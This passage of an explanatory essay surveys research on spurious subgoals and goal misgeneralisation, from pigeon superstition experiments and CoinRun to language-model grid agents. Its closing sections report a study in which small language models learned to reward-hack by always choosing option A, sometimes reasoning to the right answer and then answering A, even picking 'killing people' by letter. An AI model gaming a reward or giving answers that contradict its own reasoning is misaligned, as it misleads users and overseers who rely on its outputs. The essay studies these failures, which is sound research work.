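Models also have trouble noticing that they can't reach a goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked every action in 1,800 episodes against a hidden formal model of the task. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10 per cent of the episodes with those tasks. On the solvable tasks, the best set-up succeeded 78 per cent of the time when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but at most 40 per cent when it acted step by step. The tasks were no harder step by step, because an agent could have written the same plan first and then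 followed it. But agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions didn't hold.

Simple checks can prevent some of these failures. *SAGE* (2026) describes about 250 lines of rules that compare each step's preconditions with the current state before the agent takes it. These rules raised the share of steps that succeeded by up to 11 percentage points, and by 2 points for a planner that already made such checks.

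It is less clear how many failures come from bad subgoals. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) reports that, of 100 failed runs by a recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, 63 came from earlier errors that the agent hadn't corrected, which left later stages without the information or conditions they needed. Only 10 came directly from a bad decision. *Multi²* (2026), by contrast, attributes only 2 of 54 failures on familiar household tasks and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones to bad subgoals. In *SCOPE* (2025), replacing a model's subgoals with hand-made ones in a simple crafting game improved the success rate by only 2 per cent.

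These results depend partly on how researchers classify failures. If a robot can't pick up the sponge because the plan left out the cabinet, one reviewer may call it a planning error and another an execution error. But the crafting result doesn't depend on such a judgement, and it suggests that imperfect subgoals can be good enough when the agent learns to work with them. Extra steps seem to be common and often harmless, while missing preconditions are more dangerous because every later step can fail.

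### Easy to reach and useless

A reachability check doesn't show whether reaching the subgoal would help. In the original storeroom example, the caretaker unlocks the door on some mornings. If the employee applied Bagaria and Schaul's test for control, she would keep the corridor light on her list because she can choose whether to switch it on. She would drop "the caretaker comes early" because he does so on 20 per cent of mornings whatever she does. She would therefore remove a real cause of the open door and keep a spurious subgoal.

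What she gains from pursuing a state rather than avoiding it depends on two differences:

$$\text{gain} = \big[P(\text{state} \mid \text{seek}) - P(\text{state} \mid \text{avoid})\big] \times \big[P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{state})) - P(\text{goal} \mid do(\text{no state}))\big]$$

This product is valid under the same conditions as multiplying along a chain. Her efforts must affect the goal only through the state, and how the state came about must make no difference. The table uses an assumed 90% chance that she finds the key when she looks for it.

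| State | Difference she can make to the state | Difference the state makes to getting in | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the key | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Corridor light on | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Caretaker early | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

A check on control or reachability tests only whether the agent can bring about the subgoal. Whether the subgoal helps can also change with the situation. If the caretaker has already unlocked the door this morning, the key is as easy to find as ever, but finding it no longer helps the agent get through the door.

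Zhao (2025) suggests in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that rejecting unreachable targets also reduces goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. This can help only when the wrong goal is unreachable. The agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open could reach all of those keys, so an evaluator that rejects only unreachable targets would have approved them.

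Besides pruning, Bagaria and Schaul's program favours goals that are new to it or that have coincided with reward. This weighting proved important in a puzzle game. But like McGovern and Barto's test, it would favour the creak of the storeroom door.

Another safeguard limits how much a useless subgoal can distort what an agent learns. Hounwanou and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for progress towards its current subgoal g:

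$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$$

A language model scores how close the agent is to completing the subgoal. The agent gains reward by moving closer and loses it by moving away, so it can't build up reward by going back and forth. Rewards count slightly less the later they arrive. The paper argues that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change which behaviour is best.

Their proof relies on the extra rewards cancelling out over time, which happens only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose the employee's first subgoal is to turn on the light. Her score rises from 0 to 1 when she flips the switch, so she earns almost 1. Her next subgoal is to open the door. Her score for that subgoal starts at 0, but she keeps the earlier reward. This gives her a reason to turn on the light every morning, even though it doesn't help her get in. To remove that reason, the rule would have to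 score her new state against her new subgoal, so that flipping the switch earned her nothing.

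## Whether failure removes a spurious subgoal

A spurious subgoal ought to be easy to expose, since an agent can produce it again and again without getting any closer to its goal. Yudkowsky's lightning machine gave up after two silent flashes. For the employee to give up on the corridor light, though, several things have to be true:

- She switches the light on some mornings and leaves it off on others, so that she can compare the two.
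- She notices whether the door opens.
- When it doesn't, she blames the link between the light and the door, and not a fault in the lock.
- She can think of another explanation for the pattern she saw, such as the caretaker.
- She is still able to learn when the failures come.

The original goal may only be on hold, as Wang points out, but that does not justify keeping a subgoal that never worked. Such a subgoal can still persist if any of these conditions fails.

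### Results that fit a false belief

Suppose the employee switches on the light every morning and finds the door open 26 per cent of the time, rather than the 65 per cent she had hoped for. That is still better than the 12 per cent she remembers from mornings when the light was off, so she keeps switching it on. She continues to find the door open about as often as she now expects.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) calls this a steady state. The agent takes the action that is best given her beliefs about causes, and what she then observes fits those beliefs, so she changes neither. To find out that she is wrong, the employee would have to leave the light off for about 40 mornings, on average, before the results were 20 times as likely under the true rate of 26 per cent as under the 12 per cent she expects. She believes that each of those mornings would lower her chance of getting in by 14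 percentage points.

Precautions are especially hard to test in this way. Yudkowsky describes injunctions, rules that a machine follows because it believes they will, on very rare occasions, prevent a disaster. If the machine always obeys such a rule, it will expect an uneventful year whether or not the rule works.

### Blaming the wrong thing

The lightning machine took silence as evidence against its theory that flashes cause noise, but a broken microphone would also explain the silence. Suppose that before its first flash, the machine gives the theory an 80 per cent chance and a broken microphone a 10 per cent chance. After two silent flashes, it still gives the theory a 29 per cent chance, compared with 1 per cent if it had assumed the microphone worked. Further flashes barely change this, because a broken microphone would be silent whether or not flashes cause noise. If the machine's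 goal is real noise rather than a microphone reading, it will always estimate the net value of another flash at about 26, so it will never stop. It can avoid this by testing the microphone separately. Once it hears any other sound, it can rule out a broken microphone and count the silence fully against the theory.

Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed prediction never conclusively disproves a theory, because scientists can always adjust something else. Riegler (2007), in *Superstition in the Machine*, draws on this to argue that machines designed to find patterns risk becoming superstitious as they gain autonomy. He reports no experiment with such a machine. He also goes too far in giving all the patterns in a set of data equal status, since two patterns that fit the past equally well can predict different results for the next trial.

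An agent may also have no other explanation available. If every theory it holds gives an observation zero probability, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. *Unintended Consequences* deals with this by specifying in advance what the agent will believe after such a surprise. The paper presents this as a description of how the agent behaves and doesn't explain how the agent would come up with the new belief.

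### Beliefs that predict their own failure

Failure barely weakens a belief that predicts failure nearly every time. To keep a machine curious, Yudkowsky proposed that programmers tell it in advance that curiosity very rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does. In his example, the machine is 98 per cent confident that curiosity leads to a discovery once in a thousand tries. Each failure lowers the odds in favour of that belief by 0.1 per cent. The last column below gives the chance of each run of failures if the belief is true.

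| Failed tries in a row | Confidence that curiosity works | Chance of this run if it does work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | |
| 416 | 97% | 66% |
| 947 | 95% | 39% |
| 1,694 | 90% | 18% |
| 6,086 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 8,483 | 1% | 0.02% |

The calculation justifies persistence just as well when a belief of the same form is false. A gambler who is 98 per cent sure that wearing a lucky hat wins the jackpot one time in a thousand should still be 90 per cent sure after 1,694 losses. If the jackpot is worth 10,000 and each attempt costs 1, he should keep playing until his confidence falls below 10 per cent, which takes 6,086 losses. Even if he had started at 50 per cent, it would have taken about 2,200 losses to reach that point.

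This patience is reasonable if the initial confidence is justified. Something that works has only a 0.2 per cent chance of failing 6,086 times in a row, so an agent that waits that long before stopping will rarely abandon it. Yudkowsky's programmers are supposed to give honest figures, but an agent that is 98 per cent confident because of a few coincidences will be just as persistent.

### Pigeons that kept pecking

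Skinner (1948), in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that a bird happened to be making some movement when food arrived, which made it more likely to repeat the movement and so to be making it when food next arrived.

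While the feeding continued, food always followed a bird's ritual, as it would have if the bird had stood still, so the bird had no failures to learn from. Failures began only when Skinner stopped the food, and one bird then hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. It had been getting food once a minute, so it was already used to hopping many times without a reward. If it hopped 20 times for each feeding, 10,000 hops would amount to only 500 missed feedings.

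In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or pecked the floor. These activities rarely coincided with the next feeding, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. Just before the food came, nearly all the birds pecked at the wall around the hopper, whereas accidental reward should have led different birds to different movements. One bird at first usually had its head in the hopper when food arrived. Accidental reward should have strengthened this habit, but the bird switched to pecking after the feeding schedule changed.

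Other experiments count against Skinner's explanation. In studies reviewed in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, pigeons learned to peck a key for food and then got food whether they pecked or not. Many of them nearly stopped pecking, although pecking had often come just before food. The rituals may therefore have been partly instinctive behaviour in hungry birds that expected food. If so, the rituals are poor evidence that animals learn spurious subgoals by accident.

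In a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams, a key lit up shortly before food arrived, but if the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and no food came. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) report in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* that most of the birds kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a significant amount of food. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key that cancelled the food when pecked with a white key that didn't. They found that pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it didn't stop them from pecking.

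Lesaint and colleagues explain this with a model in which two systems share control. One plans ahead and learns that pecking loses food. The other attaches value to things that come before food, including the light, and draws the bird towards them. A weight ω sets how much the second system counts:

$$\text{pull towards pecking} = (1-\omega) \times \text{planned value} + \omega \times \text{value of the light}$$

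Suppose planning gives a value of −1 for pecking and 0 for holding back, and the light has a value of 0.5. With ω = 0.9, the pull towards pecking is 0.35, so the bird tends to peck. With ω = 0.2, the pull is −0.7, so the bird tends to hold back.

Lesaint and colleagues used these two weights to reproduce the 1969 results and those of a later study, in which pigeons pecked much less. They adjusted the model's settings by hand, and the two studies used slightly different procedures, so differences between the birds are only one possible explanation. If the model is right, the persistent birds kept pecking even though they had learned that it lost them food.

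### Rewards that never separated means from end

Programs that learn from reward should have an advantage in removing wrong goals, because training makes lower-reward actions less likely. But training can remove a wrong goal only if pursuing it sometimes earns less reward than pursuing the right one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported the first experiments to demonstrate this problem, including the one in which the agent collected more keys than it could use. Suppose a training maze had three keys and six chests. An agent that goes after keys and opens the chests it comes across will open about three, the most that any agent could, so its reward does not show that it values the keys for the wrong reason. In the new mazes, where keys were plentiful, the agent sometimes left chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory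 in the corner of the screen.

In another game, CoinRun, an agent starts on the left and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running to the end had been a good way to get the coin, but it became a spurious subgoal when the coin moved.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated how much reward to expect and guided the agent's training. Its estimates were high near the end of a level, and they were not noticeably lower when the coin was missing.

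When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in new levels. A similar change had less effect in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was at first always in the upper right corner, and the researchers then placed it at random within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese.

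If exceptions are very rare, they may affect the average reward too little to remove the spurious subgoal. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one level out of 10,000. An agent that always misses it there loses only 0.01 per cent of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training for average reward can produce the wrong goal when such levels are rare enough. It proposes training the agent to reduce its largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. In the unusual level, that gap is the full value of the coin, so the level matters however rare it is. The paper proves that this training prevents the problem if it comes close enough to its target. In experiments, current methods for reducing the largest regret did better than training for average reward but still sometimes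 produced agents with the wrong goal.

### After training stops

The CoinRun agent's network no longer changed during testing, so missing the coin in a million levels would not change how it behaved in the next. It also had no memory, so it couldn't take account of a coin it had missed a moment earlier. Yudkowsky's machine, by contrast, revises its beliefs while it acts.

Some trained agents can respond to what has just happened but may not have learned to respond to failure. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that did this correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing reward. The expert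 had always been right during training, so the agent had no practice in dealing with a wrong one.

The same researchers found a milder case in Gopher, a language model. They showed it ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out an expression. They then gave it expressions with no unknowns, and it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?"

Further training doesn't necessarily remove what an agent learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then retrained copies of them on other objects. They compared over 100 training sequences. When later given a choice between two objects, the agents still favoured features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked.

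In the sequences that showed this, the retraining mazes contained only the new object, so the agent never lost anything by pursuing the old one. The earlier training could also hinder later learning. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and the second goal's new features less, much as an employee who already relied on the light did not credit the key.

### Language models that can explain the mistake

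*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that we can learn much about more capable systems from these experiments, since many of them use very simple agents. It argues that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This ability gives a model an advantage over the maze agents, but the model may still fail to act on its own explanation.

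In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would pick up a key it did not need. The model saw a complete map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

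The model nearly always reached the goal in the grids without a door, so the key was mostly a minor distraction. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained the symbols for keys and doors, which may have made the key seem relevant. In separate tests on ordinary grids, they estimated the model's internal map from its activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the estimated map. A wasted step towards a key could therefore come from a mistake about where things are, and these results don't establish that the model had a spurious subgoal.

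*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found evidence of a different problem in similar grid worlds. Models often represented the grid's state and the value of their options more reliably than their actions suggested. The pigeons may have behaved similarly, learning that pecking worked against them and pecking anyway. The paper notes, however, that its measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

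An instrumental goal can also affect what a language model does later. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave models a main goal, such as reducing emissions, and had them spend some time pursuing an instrumental one, such as making a profit. All the models drifted further from the main goal after a longer instrumental phase, though some drifted much more than others. Stronger prompting to keep to the main goal reduced the drift. A longer phase also leaves the model with a longer record of pursuing the instrumental goal, and the model may simply continue that pattern, so the result is not clear evidence that the instrumental goal had become a goal in itself.

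### When the right answer was always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) caused the error deliberately, so its origin is much clearer. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained small language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 of them. The models earned a reward for choosing the right option and for using the required format. The right answer was always option A for some copies of each model, while its position varied for the others. The researchers then tested all the copies on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions.

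| Model | Training | Correct | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Answer in varied positions | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Answer always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Answer in varied positions | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Answer always A | 31% | 94% |

During the biased training, choosing A earned the reward more reliably than solving the problem. A model that solves 82 per cent of the problems could raise its score to 100 per cent by always choosing A. In the test, A is right only about a quarter of the time, the same as any other fixed choice. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, perhaps because the shortcut would have raised their scores less. But size alone doesn't explain which models did this, since the Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not.

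Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. In one example, a model with 3 billion parameters correctly calculated that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but answered A. A strict check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found this mismatch in 19 per cent of the model's answers, while another language model acting as a judge found it in 66 per cent. For copies trained with varied positions, the figures were 0 and 6 per cent. The reward depended on the chosen option and not on the reasoning, so training did not penalise a mismatch between them.

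Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with the correct answer in varied positions, so that choosing A failed about three times in four. The extra training removed the mismatch almost completely in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the judge still found it in 25 per cent of answers, down from 43 per cent.

The habit was harder to remove outside maths. The researchers tested the models on 50 questions in subjects such as biology and logic, which had not been part of the training. Before the extra training, the biased copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A on 72 to 80 per cent of these questions, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for the unbiased copies. Afterwards, two of the three biased copies still chose A about 84 per cent of the time. With only 50 questions, the exact figures are uncertain.

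The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and earning it through honest work (option B). The biased 1.5-billion-parameter model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts, and still did so in 70 per cent after the extra training. It never chose killing when the options were swapped, so it was choosing by the option's letter rather than its content.

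These results come from small models with one very strong bias, and weaker biases might have weaker effects. The researchers didn't test whether moving the answer in a few questions from the start would have prevented the habit, as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. The extra training exposed the models to many failures, but only on maths questions. A model could get the full reward by learning not to always choose A in maths, while keeping the habit everywhere else.
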